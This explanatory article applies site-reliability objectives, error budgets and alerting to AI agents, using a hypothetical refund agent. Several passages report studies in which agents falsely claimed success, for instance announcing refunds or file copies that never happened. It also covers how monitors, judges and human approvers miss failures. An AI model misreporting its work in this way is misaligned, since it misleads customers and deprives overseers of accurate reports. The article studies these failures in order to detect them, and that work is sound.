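# Service-level objectives and error budgets for setting the strictness of AI agent checks and alerts

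## What are service-level objectives, error budgets and runtime checks?

A service-level objective (SLO) is a target for how often a service must work properly over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. The failures the target allows are the service's error budget. Both ideas come from site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of having software engineers run large online services. SRE teams use them to decide which faults need a person's attention and which can wait. AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other software. Developers add runtime checks, tests that can stop a piece of an agent's work before it reaches anyone, and someone must similarly decide how strict those checks should be.

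### Indicators, objectives and budgets

Site reliability engineering (SRE) began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss joined the company and took over a "production team" of seven engineers. His chapter *Introduction*, in Google's first SRE book, describes the conflict he wanted to resolve between developers, who wanted to release new features, and operators, who were on call and wanted nothing to break. These aims conflicted because most outages follow a change of some kind. An error budget gives both groups a shared limit on failures. Developers may take risks with releases while the service is below the limit, and they slow down once it reaches it.

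*Site Reliability Engineering* came out in 2016, followed by a practical companion, O'Reilly's *The Site Reliability Workbook*, in 2018 and a completely rewritten second edition by Beyer, Jones and colleagues in October 2026. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues still call objectives and error budgets the industry standard. They write for Google, so they are hardly neutral, but the vocabulary has spread well beyond the company. A software package named *Agent SRE* already offers error budgets for AI agents.

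Everything starts from a service-level indicator (SLI), a measurement of how well the service is doing. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of the workbook, recommends building it as a ratio wherever possible:

SLI = good events ÷ total events

The objective is the value this ratio has to reach over the period, and the error budget follows by subtraction:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × total events

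In the chapter's example, a service receives 3 million requests in four weeks, and its objective is for 99.9% of them to succeed. Its error budget is the remaining 0.1%, or 3,000 errors. An outage that causes 1,500 errors uses half of the budget.

A service-level objective is usable only if its parts are specified. In *The One With SLOs and Sal Furino*, a Google podcast episode, Bloomberg reliability engineer Sal Furino lists four parts for an online shop's checkout: what to measure (the time a checkout takes), the limit a single event must meet (500 milliseconds), the share of events that must meet it (99.9%) and the window (the past 24 hours). He then explains, in terms a manager could understand, that the error budget allows 0.1% of checkout requests to take longer than 500 milliseconds in any 24 hours.

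People often say "SLA" when they mean SLO. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users, explicit or implicit, that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to a missed objective. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, from the first book, suggests asking what happens if the service misses the target. If nobody has specified a consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search, for example, has no SLA with the public, although an outage still reduces the company's advertising revenue and harms its reputation. The discussion below covers SLOs, which a team can set for itself and revise as it learns more.

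### Agent runs and quiet failures

An agent run is one task from request to final result, including every model call and tool call. For example, an agent might handle refunds for an online shop. In each run, it reads a customer's message, looks up the order, compares the request with the shop's refund policy, instructs the payment system and writes a reply. The agent makes 20 runs an hour around the clock, or 14,400 in 30 days. Its owners have decided that 95% of runs should be correct, so the error budget is 5% of 14,400, or 720 failures, an average of one an hour. If the agent failed twice as often, it would have a burn rate of 2 and use up the 30-day budget in 15 days.

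An AI agent's failures are harder to count than a web server's, which usually leave a trace. Under HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, every response carries a status code, with 200 meaning success and codes from 500 up meaning that the server failed. In its worked example, Google counts the 500s as bad events and everything else as good. For the refund agent, that rule would catch the runs in which the payment system was down but miss the run in which the agent refunded $400 on a $40 order, because the payment system accepted the instruction and returned a 200.

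Reliability engineers call this kind of failure a correctness failure. Furino gives the example of a diner that quickly serves a customer a medium-rare steak when the customer ordered it well done. The first SRE book says that all systems should care about correctness, but that it usually isn't SRE's responsibility because it tends to be a property of the data rather than the infrastructure. That division of labour suits a web server but not an agent, because the agent's whole product is the decision about what to refund and to whom.

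AI agents can fail without producing an error message. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs on tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation that grades agents by the final state of a database, regardless of what they tell the customer. The agents came from eight model families of the Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 generation, which newer models have since overtaken. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by telling the customer that the job was done, which Advani calls false success. One airline agent reported a $686 refund to the customer's card, but the database held no record of it. False success made up a little under half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. It made up 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though that figure rests on only 15 cases and Advani declines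 to draw a causal conclusion from it. Across models, the share ranged from 13% to 79% of failures.

Sometimes the fault starts in the software that the agent calls. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces through which one program sends requests to another). They sent queries with small, plausible mistakes, such as a misnamed filter. For at least one such mistake, 11 of the 15 returned a 200, the HTTP code for success, with a believable wrong result, so an agent would have no sign that anything went wrong. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large.

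The model's output can also hide an error that did occur. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a personal-assistant agent in continuous use since March 2026. The paper ranks failures as most dangerous when the language model rewrote an error from an underlying component as fluent, plausible content for the user. The system had 4,286 unit tests at the time.

### What a check does and what an alert does

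A runtime check is a test that software applies to an agent's output or action while the agent is working. Depending on the result, the run continues, stops, or goes to a person. For the refund agent, a simple check would compare the proposed refund with the order total just before the payment goes out.

SilentGuard, a system built by Dip and colleagues, uses a subtler runtime check. Suppose an agent queries a catalogue of 400 samples for the number that come from humans. The harness, which is the code that runs the agent's tool calls, then makes its own queries for the number that do *not* come from humans and the total number of samples. The first two counts must add up to the third. If the catalogue ignored the filter, it returns 400 each time, and because 400 plus 400 is not 400, the harness can detect the error without having the correct count. It repeats the query once and, if the sum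 fails again, withholds the number from the agent. Rules that the harness has only learned from past examples may be wrong, so when a result breaks one of those, it generally leaves the number visible and attaches a warning.

The check prevented far more wrong answers when it could stop the agent than when it could only warn it. With faults planted in the service, seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of unguarded runs. A warning from the check reduced this to 70.1%, while withholding the number reduced it to 1.7%. However, the agent then mostly reported that it could not determine the count, so the user avoided a wrong answer but did not get the right one. Similarly, a refund check that stops a run protects the shop's money but leaves a customer waiting.

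An alert is a message that software sends to a person who needs to act, based on a rate measured over many runs. A page requires immediate action at any hour, while a ticket requires action within working days. Google adds a third kind of output, the log, which people read only when something else gives them a reason to.

For the refund agent, a check examines a single refund just before the money moves and need not involve a human. An alert compares a longer period, say the last six hours of refunds, with the objective. One wrong refund should not wake anyone, because the budget allows for about one an hour, but ten an hour should. By then the money from those refunds has gone, so the alert can only help with later ones. However, a check on single refunds can't show that failures have tripled since Tuesday's change of model.

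### How checks and alerts go wrong

A false alarm is a check or an alert that fires when nothing significant is wrong. A false stop is a false alarm from a runtime check that halts or diverts a good run. An escaped failure is a failed run that passed every check and reached the user.

Precision and recall measure how well an alarm works. Precision is the share of alarms that were justified, and recall is the share of real failures that raised an alarm. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines both for alerts, which are meant to detect a "significant event", meaning one that uses up a large part of the error budget. A check is meant to detect a single failed run.

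The ratios are easy to misjudge when failures are rare. Among the methods that Dip and colleagues tried was a second language model acting as a judge, with the results of the consistency queries in front of it. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a planted fault and 13.9% of the clean ones, which sounds respectable. Now give the refund agent a check with those same rates, and suppose the agent fails exactly as often as its budget permits. (The rates come from questions about database counts, so this is arithmetic and no forecast for refunds.)

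| | Check stops the run | Check passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| 720 failed runs | 593 justified stops | 127 escaped failures |
| 13,680 good runs | 1,902 false stops | 11,778 correct results |

Recall is 82%. Precision is 24% (593 of 2,495 stops), so about three in four stops affect a customer whose refund was in order. That is 63 such customers a day. Because there are 19 good runs for every failure, even a modest rate of false alarms on good runs produces more false stops than justified ones.

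Strictness is how readily a check stops a run. A stricter check misses fewer bad runs but stops more good ones. Advani measured this tradeoff for a small statistical classifier that flags suspicious transcripts for human review. When it flagged 5% of runs, 72% of the flags were correct and it caught 51% of the false successes. At 10%, 50% of the flags were correct and it caught 72% of the false successes. At 20%, only 31% of the flags were correct, but it caught 89%. The classifier reads finished runs, so it is not a runtime check, but a runtime check with an adjustable threshold involves the same tradeoff. These figures alone don't determine which threshold to choose.

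### Strictness without a written target

In practice, teams usually set a check's strictness by instinct, and each decision seems reasonable to the person who makes it. For example, when the refund agent pays out a large sum in error, someone tightens the check that afternoon. Over the next weeks, the support queue fills with customers whose valid refunds are stuck, and the staff who release them by hand begin to approve everything. Someone then loosens the check again or switches it off.

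The history is better documented for ordinary software than for agents. In Google's account of the years before error budgets, operations teams added a launch check for every problem that had ever caused an outage, regardless of the check's value. Developers responded by relabelling launches as "flag flips" or splitting up products so that fewer features had to go through review. The agent system in *When Errors Become Narratives* had accumulated 827 governance checks. An audit of 15 incidents found that the checks had prevented none of them in advance, though they blocked 87% of repeats.

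These teams had no agreed figure for acceptable failure. Google describes a common starting point as a live system with some monitoring, no formal objectives and "an unspoken goal of 100% uptime". Under that goal, every failure that gets past a check is a reason to make the check stricter, and teams have no number to cite when false stops are a reason to loosen it. A written objective gives them one. If the budget is 720 wrong refunds a month and 127 get past the check, the shop has room to loosen it and pay some of those 1,902 waiting customers at once. If the agent gets worse and 900 get past, the shop has no room to loosen the check, however long the support queue has grown.

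## Why alert on harm to users rather than on every anomaly?

A service-level objective sets how many failures a team will accept, but not which anomalies in an agent's logs deserve a person's attention. Site reliability engineers mostly advise against alerting on rejected tool calls, detours in a run or late replies, even though any of these could be the start of something serious. They prefer to alert on symptoms, meaning what users experience, such as a failed request or a wrong refund. They use causes, the internal faults that may lead to symptoms, mainly for diagnosis.

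### The case for symptoms

Rob Ewaschuk set out this view in *My Philosophy on Alerting* after seven years of on-call work. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's first SRE book, grew out of his document. Current guidance still recommends this approach, including *Alerting* from the makers of Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system.

Ewaschuk's main example is a database whose users can't get their data when its servers are unreachable. He would alert on the failed queries rather than on the unreachable servers. Queries can also fail because of a network fault, an overloaded processor or something nobody has thought of, so the team needs the alert on failed queries anyway. An alert on unreachable servers would then be a duplicate that needs its own tuning. It could also fire when users aren't harmed, because someone may be retiring an old server on purpose or the software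 may now switch to a spare by itself.

The remaining premise is that people have limited attention. Ewaschuk found that he could respond to a page with real urgency only a few times a day. Google says that when pages come more often than that, employees second-guess, skim or ignore alerts, including the occasional real one.

The causes of the refund agent's failures are at least as hard to list as the causes of a database's failures. The agent might pay the wrong amount because of a new model, an edited prompt, an outdated copy of the refund policy or an order system that returns someone else's order. One alert on the rate of wrong refunds covers all of these causes, as well as any that the agent's owners have missed.

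Whether a problem counts as a symptom or a cause depends on which system a team runs. In Google's example, slow database reads are a symptom for the engineers who run the database and a cause for those who run the website. Ewaschuk therefore advises measuring close to the user, where the effects of retries and backups are visible, but not so close that a customer's bad internet connection pages an engineer.

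### Four events in the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent's owners have to decide what to do about four kinds of event.

| Event | Normal response | When to do more |
|---|---|---|
| A malformed tool call succeeds on retry | Log it | Open a ticket if first attempts start failing much more often |
| A run takes unusually long | Log it | Stop the run at a fixed time limit and hand it to staff |
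| The agent proposes a refund for the wrong amount | Stop the run before payment | Page someone if wrong refunds are reaching customers at a high rate |
| Users correct the agent more often | Open a ticket | Page someone if the rise is steep |

The malformed call harms nobody, because the customer gets the right refund a moment later. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes an "error", which is a problematic step, from a "failure", which is the final outcome of the run. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares the software that surrounds a model, agents recovered from 89.8% of the tool errors in a general sample of runs, and 403 of 1,400 runs with full marks contained an error. An alert on every tool error would mostly report problems that the agent had already overcome.

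Errors are still worth logging. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) covers process errors of all kinds in agents that research questions online. At least one error appeared in 97.3% of failed runs, and errors made up 17.4% of the steps in failed runs, compared with 6.3% in successful ones. An error log can therefore help someone who already knows that a run failed, but it is a poor way to find failures because successful runs contain errors too. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports similar tool-error rates in the successful and failed tasks of an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

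Retrying a payment requires more care. If the payment system issued a refund on the first attempt but its reply was lost, a retry pays the customer twice. The total refund is then wrong, even though the log shows a successful recovery.

The evidence on long runs is mixed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), with 1,000 runs across four sets of tasks, found that failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the sets. But *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* found that failed and successful runs made similar numbers of tool calls. Harder tasks, such as returning parts of three orders, also take longer, so length alone should be logged but shouldn't trigger an alert. A long wait is itself a symptom, though, so the software should stop the run at some limit, say ten minutes, and pass the customer to staff, which doesn't require waking an engineer.

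The wrong refund is certain to cause harm unless a runtime check stops the payment. If the error is found only afterwards, the owners count it against the error budget and open a ticket to correct the refund, but a single wrong refund still doesn't justify a page. *Day 26（下）｜AI Alerting* (dstjustin, 2026), a practitioner's tutorial, applies a similar rule to AI systems in general. One bad answer goes into a sample for later review, while an alert pages the engineer on call when the error budget is shrinking rapidly. The tutorial makes an exception for unauthorised actions that succeed, because some single events need a response whatever the rate.

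A rise in user corrections is a noisy symptom. The agent may be getting worse, or the shop may have added a button that makes complaining easier. Someone should read the affected runs within a working day or two, so the rise warrants a ticket. dstjustin treats a fall in quality as a signal only if it rests on at least 100 runs and exceeds three percentage points, and stresses that both numbers are illustrations. The refund agent needs five hours to make 100 runs, so nobody could confirm a small rise quickly. A steep rise justifies a page if, for example, corrections point to ten wrong refunds an hour, because that rate would use up the month's budget of 720 in three days.

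Tickets work only if somebody has to close them. Ewaschuk warns against sending minor alerts to a mailing list or chat channel, where people soon learn to ignore them all. He suggests listing any known causes in the page about the symptom, so that an engineer paged about wrong refunds could see at once that the order system has also been returning errors.

### Do needless alarms make people miss real ones?

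Google's Bigtable team, which runs an internal storage system, used to receive emails when the service was close to missing its objective and pages when it fell short. There were so many alerts that engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the few problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed the objective, turned off the emails and used the time to fix the underlying faults. Google gives no figures for the improvement, so this is weaker evidence than other sources provide.

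Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians, including more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance fell by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. This was an observational comparison between clinicians, and a rejected reminder isn't necessarily a mistake. They also found no sign that clinicians tired of six newly introduced reminders over time. Volume and repetition, which a team can reduce, seem to matter more than familiarity.

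Some people cope well with many alarms. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarises a study in which researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm called for action. The researchers attribute this to nurses' skill at predicting which alarms would matter. An engineer looking at 40 identical messages has much less information for making that prediction. Severity labels may help. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues, in which clinicians accepted the most severe drug warnings 100% of the time where the software ranked warnings by severity and 34% of the time where it didn't. Other differences between the hospitals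 may explain some of the gap.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) analyses results from 51 volunteers who each judged 50 simulated security alarms. They were randomly assigned to a group in which either 50% or 86% of the alarms were false. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and the median precision of its decisions to escalate was 0.33, against 0.80 for the other group. Both groups caught about 85% of the real attacks.

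The drop in precision looks worse than it is because real attacks were scarcer in the 86% group. Even if people in that group had judged each alarm exactly as well as those in the 50% group, this scarcity alone would have lowered their precision to about 0.39. The share of correct decisions was almost the same in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms waste time, but gives little evidence that they make people careless. It also lasted only an hour, so it did not test how people respond to false alarms after weeks on call.

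The closest evidence for AI agents comes from people who approve an agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

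Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Fatigue also can't fully explain the approvals, since five in six people approved the dangerous command early on, while they were still fresh. In ordinary use, customers approve 97% of such prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so people evidently can say no to an agent when the question seems worth considering.

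In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to review every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For a second group, a model let routine actions through and sent ten to people for a decision, including all seven that overreached. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, but the group blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, which was no improvement. A third group wrote its own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked roughly 20 percentage points less than the group that reviewed every action.

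Yan's sessions took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, and a user might have welcomed some of the extra actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance. Even so, cutting the number of prompts did not make people more careful with the rest. The content of the prompts also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions had gone through on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

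The imaginary refund check from earlier would send staff 83 stopped refunds a day, 63 of them valid. On this evidence, reviewing the 63 will take staff time, and staff may well learn to approve whatever comes up. Letting most of the 63 through without review would save that time but would not guarantee that staff catch the bad refunds, so each stopped refund should also come with the order total, the proposed amount and the reason for the stop.

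### Harm that users don't notice

Some failures produce no complaints for weeks. A customer who receives $40 instead of $45 may never check, and one who receives $400 has little reason to report it. dstjustin points out that a wrong answer can look normal until somebody acts on it. If only user reports counted as symptoms, an agent could exceed its error budget for a month without triggering an alert.

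The answer is to define a symptom by what happened to the user, whether or not the user noticed. Google already does this for web services by counting a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error. Google adds that only tests of the whole system, from request to result, can detect such errors. For the refund agent, this means grading a sample of finished runs against the order records and alerting on the failure rate, so that complaints are only one of several sources of evidence.

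Another objection is that some internal signals reliably come before harm, so waiting for it would be foolish. Ewaschuk agrees. A service that is about to run out of storage may show no symptoms until it stops working. His example rule pages someone when a quota is more than 80% used and will run out within four hours, but he would open a ticket if it will run out within four days. Google says engineers should worry only about "very definite, very imminent causes". The payment system's password likewise warrants a ticket three weeks before it expires and a page three hours before, because every refund will fail once it does.

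Most signals are less certain than an expiry date, but a team can check them against its own records. Suppose the rate of rejected tool calls doubled on ten occasions last quarter, and many wrong refunds followed on three of them. Ewaschuk considers any alert broken if it is right less than half the time, so this one shouldn't page anybody, though it could still open a ticket. Now suppose the refund policy failed to load twice, and nearly every refund afterwards was wrong. Two cases are little evidence, but the mechanism is obvious enough to justify a page.

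Alerts based on overall harm to users can miss a fault that affects only a small group. If 1% of the shop's customers pay in a foreign currency and the agent gets all of their refunds wrong, it produces 144 failures in 30 days, a fifth of the budget. These failures occur about once every five hours, too rarely to stand out from the others. Ewaschuk accepts an alert on the cause when a known fault is too small to show up in the overall rate. Opening a ticket whenever the agent handles a currency it has no rule for would reveal this problem on the first day.

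Engineers also disagree about how strictly to separate symptoms from causes. Davidovič and Beyer (2019), in *Reduce toil through better alerting*, argue that sorting every alert into one or the other creates needless work. Mineiro (2020), who headed site reliability engineering at the online retailer Zalando, argues that paging only on symptoms is unfair because it wakes the teams closest to the customer for other teams' faults. Alerts at every layer would exhaust everyone, so he proposes paging only the team nearest to the fault. If a fault in the order database led the refund agent to issue many wrong refunds, the alert would page the database team.

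Google Cloud suggests handling known causes with automation, so they need no alert. If the refund policy fails to load, for example, the software can hold every refund until it loads. This keeps the agent from paying wrong amounts, but customers have to wait, so the system should page somebody if the policy doesn't load within a few minutes.

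## What should count as a failed agent run?

To alert on harm to users, a team needs a rule for deciding which agent runs harmed someone. Status codes settle most cases for a web server, but an agent's owners have to write their own rule. They choose a unit to count, define a good result, set a deadline and decide how to treat runs that end without a clear result. Any of these choices can move the measured success rate by several percentage points, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

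Google distinguishes an indicator's specification, which names the outcome that matters to users, from its implementation, which adds a way to measure that outcome. For the refund agent, the specification might be the share of refund requests that get the right result in time. One implementation would look up each refund in the payment system, while another would have a language model read the conversation. These implementations can give very different numbers for the same runs.

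### Calls, runs and goals

The owners could count model calls, steps, whole runs or user goals. Calls and steps are the easiest because the software already logs them, but agents recover from many errors, and many failed runs contain no visible error. In one test setting in *The Cost of Failure* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded in 61.5% of the runs that contained a visible execution error, such as a malformed call, and in 90.9% of those that didn't. Only 19.1% of the runs contained such an error, so an indicator built on errors would have missed about half of the failures. (These figures cover runs in which the model called at least one tool.)

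A user goal is closer than a single run to what the customer cares about. Someone who writes to the shop three times about one broken kettle has one goal, but the agent makes three runs. Goals that need several runs fail more often than single runs do. If a return takes three runs and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, only 86% of such returns succeed.

It is hard to tell when a customer's attempt to reach a goal has ended. Google recommends measuring "critical user journeys", such as finding and buying a product, but notes the difficulty of telling a user who failed at the third step from one who got distracted. The refund agent's customers may also wait a week before writing again, which is too slow for an alert. A run is a better main unit because it ends in something the customer sees, and there are 20 runs an hour. The owners can also group runs by order number to get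 a second, slower measure of how often customers reach their goals.

### Writing down success before the run

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) proposes a "completion contract" for each task. The contract states a condition that a program can check, a start time and deadline, who is responsible for meeting the condition, and what to do if they don't. An operator fills it in from a template before the agent receives the task, so the agent never sets the standard for its own work.

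How precise should the condition be? Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. "The agent handled the refund properly" would fail that test. The following version has a better chance. Within ten minutes of the customer's request:

- the payment system shows exactly one refund for the order, to the original card, for the amount the policy gives (or no refund if the policy gives none);
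- the agent checked the customer's identity before paying;
- no other order or account has changed;
- the reply tells the customer what actually happened.

The word "exactly" means that a run fails if a retry pays the customer twice. The third line covers a case from Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, an article from the software company Salesforce, in which an agent refunds the right invoice but also alters a different customer's record. Salesforce's benchmark passes a task only if every such requirement is met.

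People disagree about how far the definition of failure should cover the agent's procedure as well as its result. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that the tau-bench customer-service benchmark had marked as successes. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better deal, but failed the test as written. The airline might have judged that run less favorably. A reasonable compromise is to require a step only if skipping it would be a failure in its own right. An identity check before a payment meets that standard, because skipping it is dangerous even when the customer turns out to be genuine, but it doesn't matter whether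 the agent reads the policy before or after the order.

The deadline should be chosen as carefully as the rest of the condition. In the experiment by Orzechowski and colleagues, agents copied files between storage sites, and the researchers scored the same 56 recorded runs against several deadlines. No copies had arrived by 10 seconds, 27% had arrived by 20 seconds, 59% by 30, and 64% by 40. Their scheme still counts a late copy as a failure, but the record also shows that it eventually arrived.

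For the refund agent, ten minutes is enough time for the refund to appear in the payment system. The customer's bank may then take days to credit the money, but the agent can't affect that delay, so it belongs in a separate indicator for the payment provider.

A success condition detects only the errors it checks for. The file-copying contract checked only that the destination had the expected number of bytes, so a corrupted copy of the right length would have passed. If the refund condition left out "to the original card", the agent could pay the right amount to a stranger and the run would still count as a success.

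### Refusals, handovers, cancellations and unknown results

Many runs don't end in a plain success or failure. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs*, from a report on how companies adopt objectives, divides good events by *valid* events rather than by all events. A team can therefore exclude some runs from the count, but exclusions can hide failures, and the report advises making them rarely.

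Refusals don't need to be excluded from the count. A refusal with the correct reason is a good run if the policy entitles the customer to nothing. If the customer was owed $40, the refusal is a failed run, just as a refund of the wrong amount would be.

Runs that customers cancel are harder to classify. If a customer closes the chat after 20 seconds, the owners learn little about the agent and can leave the run out. A run counts as failed if the customer gives up after the ten-minute deadline. If the agent had already moved money when the customer left, the owners should grade the run like any other, because the amount could still be wrong.

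Handovers to staff cause the most argument. If they count as good runs, an agent that hands over every customer scores 100%. Counting them as failures gives the owners a reason to discourage the agent from asking for help when it should, such as with a suspicious claim.

Sometimes nobody can establish a run's result, perhaps because the payment system's records were unavailable. Orzechowski and colleagues give these runs a separate verdict, "NotDetermined", and never treat a failed reading as evidence of success. The outage that hid the result may also have broken the refund. If so, these runs are worse than average, and dropping them from the count makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

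Suppose nobody cancels any of the refund agent's runs in a month. Of its 14,400 runs, 12,960 end with the right result, 432 with a wrong one, 720 with a handover and 288 with a result that nobody can determine. The success rate depends on how the owners count the last two groups.

| | Undetermined runs left out | Undetermined runs count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers count as good | 96.9% | 95.0% |
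| Handovers count as failures | 91.8% | 90.0% |

The same month can comfortably beat a 95% target, meet it exactly or clearly miss it, depending on what counts as a failed run. The owners therefore have to decide what counts before they see the figures.

The top right cell is the best choice for an indicator of correctness. A handover doesn't cause an incorrect payment, so it shouldn't count against the budget for wrong results, as long as a member of staff receives the case within the ten minutes. The same applies to a run that a runtime check stops and sends to staff. To prevent the agent from handing over everything, the owners can add a second indicator, the share of runs that it finishes without staff, which is at most 95% in this month. Undetermined runs count as failures until someone finds the result. Payment records have timestamps, so the owners can usually classify those runs once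 the records are back.

### Comparing the signals

The owners also need evidence of whether the condition was met. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) separates two choices that people often conflate, which are what a verifier reads (the transcript or the final state of the system) and what does the reading (a fixed program or a language model). A program can only compare what it reads against something its author wrote in advance, whereas a model with a written rubric may recognise a case the author never listed.

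The agent's own report is the easiest evidence to collect and the least trustworthy. O'Reilly notes a similar conflict of interest in ordinary servers, which measure the quality of their own responses and may not detect bad ones. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents asked to review sets of files, sorts incomplete reviews by whether the agent falsely claims to have read everything, admits that it didn't, or doesn't mention the gap. This difference matters a lot to customers, because if the agent admits the gap, they know to ask someone else.

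User behaviour provides evidence independent of the agent, but many failures draw no complaint, so it is more useful for testing an indicator than for replacing one. Anthropic notes that feedback does reveal failures nobody thought to look for. Google plots the number of support tickets each day against the share of the error budget lost that day. In its example, the two roughly move together, except that one day with only five tickets used 10% of the budget and another with 40 tickets used none. On a day like the second, users may be having a problem that the indicator doesn't measure.

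Orzechowski and colleagues compared most of the remaining signals on the same runs. They used a live service that presents storage sites with different operators as a single system, where a change at one site takes time to reach the others. Each agent had to either copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. The researchers ran seven models from five families, including Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Llama 3.3, eight times each, for a total of 56 trials per combination of task and conditions. A separate program, whose readings the agents couldn't see, checked the state of the files until the 30-second deadline. In a further 56 copying trials, they slowed the transfer by 35 seconds, so that no agent could succeed in time even though every call went through and every component looked healthy.

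The table gives the number of mistakes for each way of deciding whether the task was complete.

| Evidence | Copying: failures accepted (of 23) | Copying: successes not accepted (of 33) | Slowed copying: failures accepted (of 56) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Error codes and service health | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Language model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
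| One look at the files when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The researchers decided which trials had failed by repeatedly checking the files until the deadline, so those checks were correct by definition.

Health monitoring did worst when the transfer was slow, which is when a team would most want its help. It accepted 47 of the 56 failures because nothing had technically gone wrong. On ordinary copying, agents had checked something before making 20 of their 21 false reports. Six agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway, five took the successful submission of the transfer job as proof of arrival, and four read the total size of a folder instead of the size of the file. Telling an agent to check its work is therefore not enough, since it may check the wrong thing or ignore the result.

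The transcript judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted almost no failures, but it also didn't accept 20 of the 33 successful copies or any of the 40 successful deletions. For the deletions, it mostly answered that it couldn't tell, which was fair because the transcript didn't contain the state of the files.

Other transcript judges have been too trusting. Advani tried five models with several prompts on customer-service runs and scored how well each separated false claims of success from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing language misled them. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), however, a judge that could see the tool calls generally noticed when an agent claimed success without finishing. These studies used different models, tasks and instructions,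 so an owner can't assume that a transcript judge will be too strict or too trusting, and has to measure its mistakes on the agent's own runs before relying on the failure rate it reports.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. If the refund agent and its judge both rely on the same outdated copy of the refund policy, they will agree on the wrong amount, and so would any additional judges using that copy. The paper cites a comparison of rules for approving payments. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

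Checking the actual state can also miss failures. The single look at the files was nearly perfect for copying but accepted nine of the 16 failed deletions. The owners also have to check the right state. One agent in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* told its user that a flight booking was complete and added both flights to the calendar, although it had never confirmed the reservation. A check of the calendar would have found both flights and missed the failure.

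For the refund agent, a program can compare every run with the payment system and confirm that exactly one refund exists and that the reply states the same amount. This requires read-only access to the payment records, which is always available in a benchmark but may not be in a real deployment. Whether the customer's kettle arrived broken is a matter of judgement. People or a language model can grade that on a sample of runs, as long as the owners correct the result for the graders' mistakes.

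### Enforcing the verdict

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran new trials in which the separate program had to confirm the result before the agent could report completion. If the condition hadn't been met by the deadline, the system recorded a failure and tried to recover for up to three rounds. Depending on the evidence, it sent the agent back with the correct target, waited for the service to catch up, or did both.

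All 56 ordinary copying trials ended with a confirmed copy. Of the 56 trials with the slowed transfer, 53 ended with a confirmed copy after missing the first deadline, and the other three ended with an explicit statement that nobody had verified the result. All 50 deletion trials succeeded. Six more were planned, but the file wasn't properly in place beforehand. Later checks contradicted none of the confirmed results, but with 109 confirmed copies, the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 3.4%.

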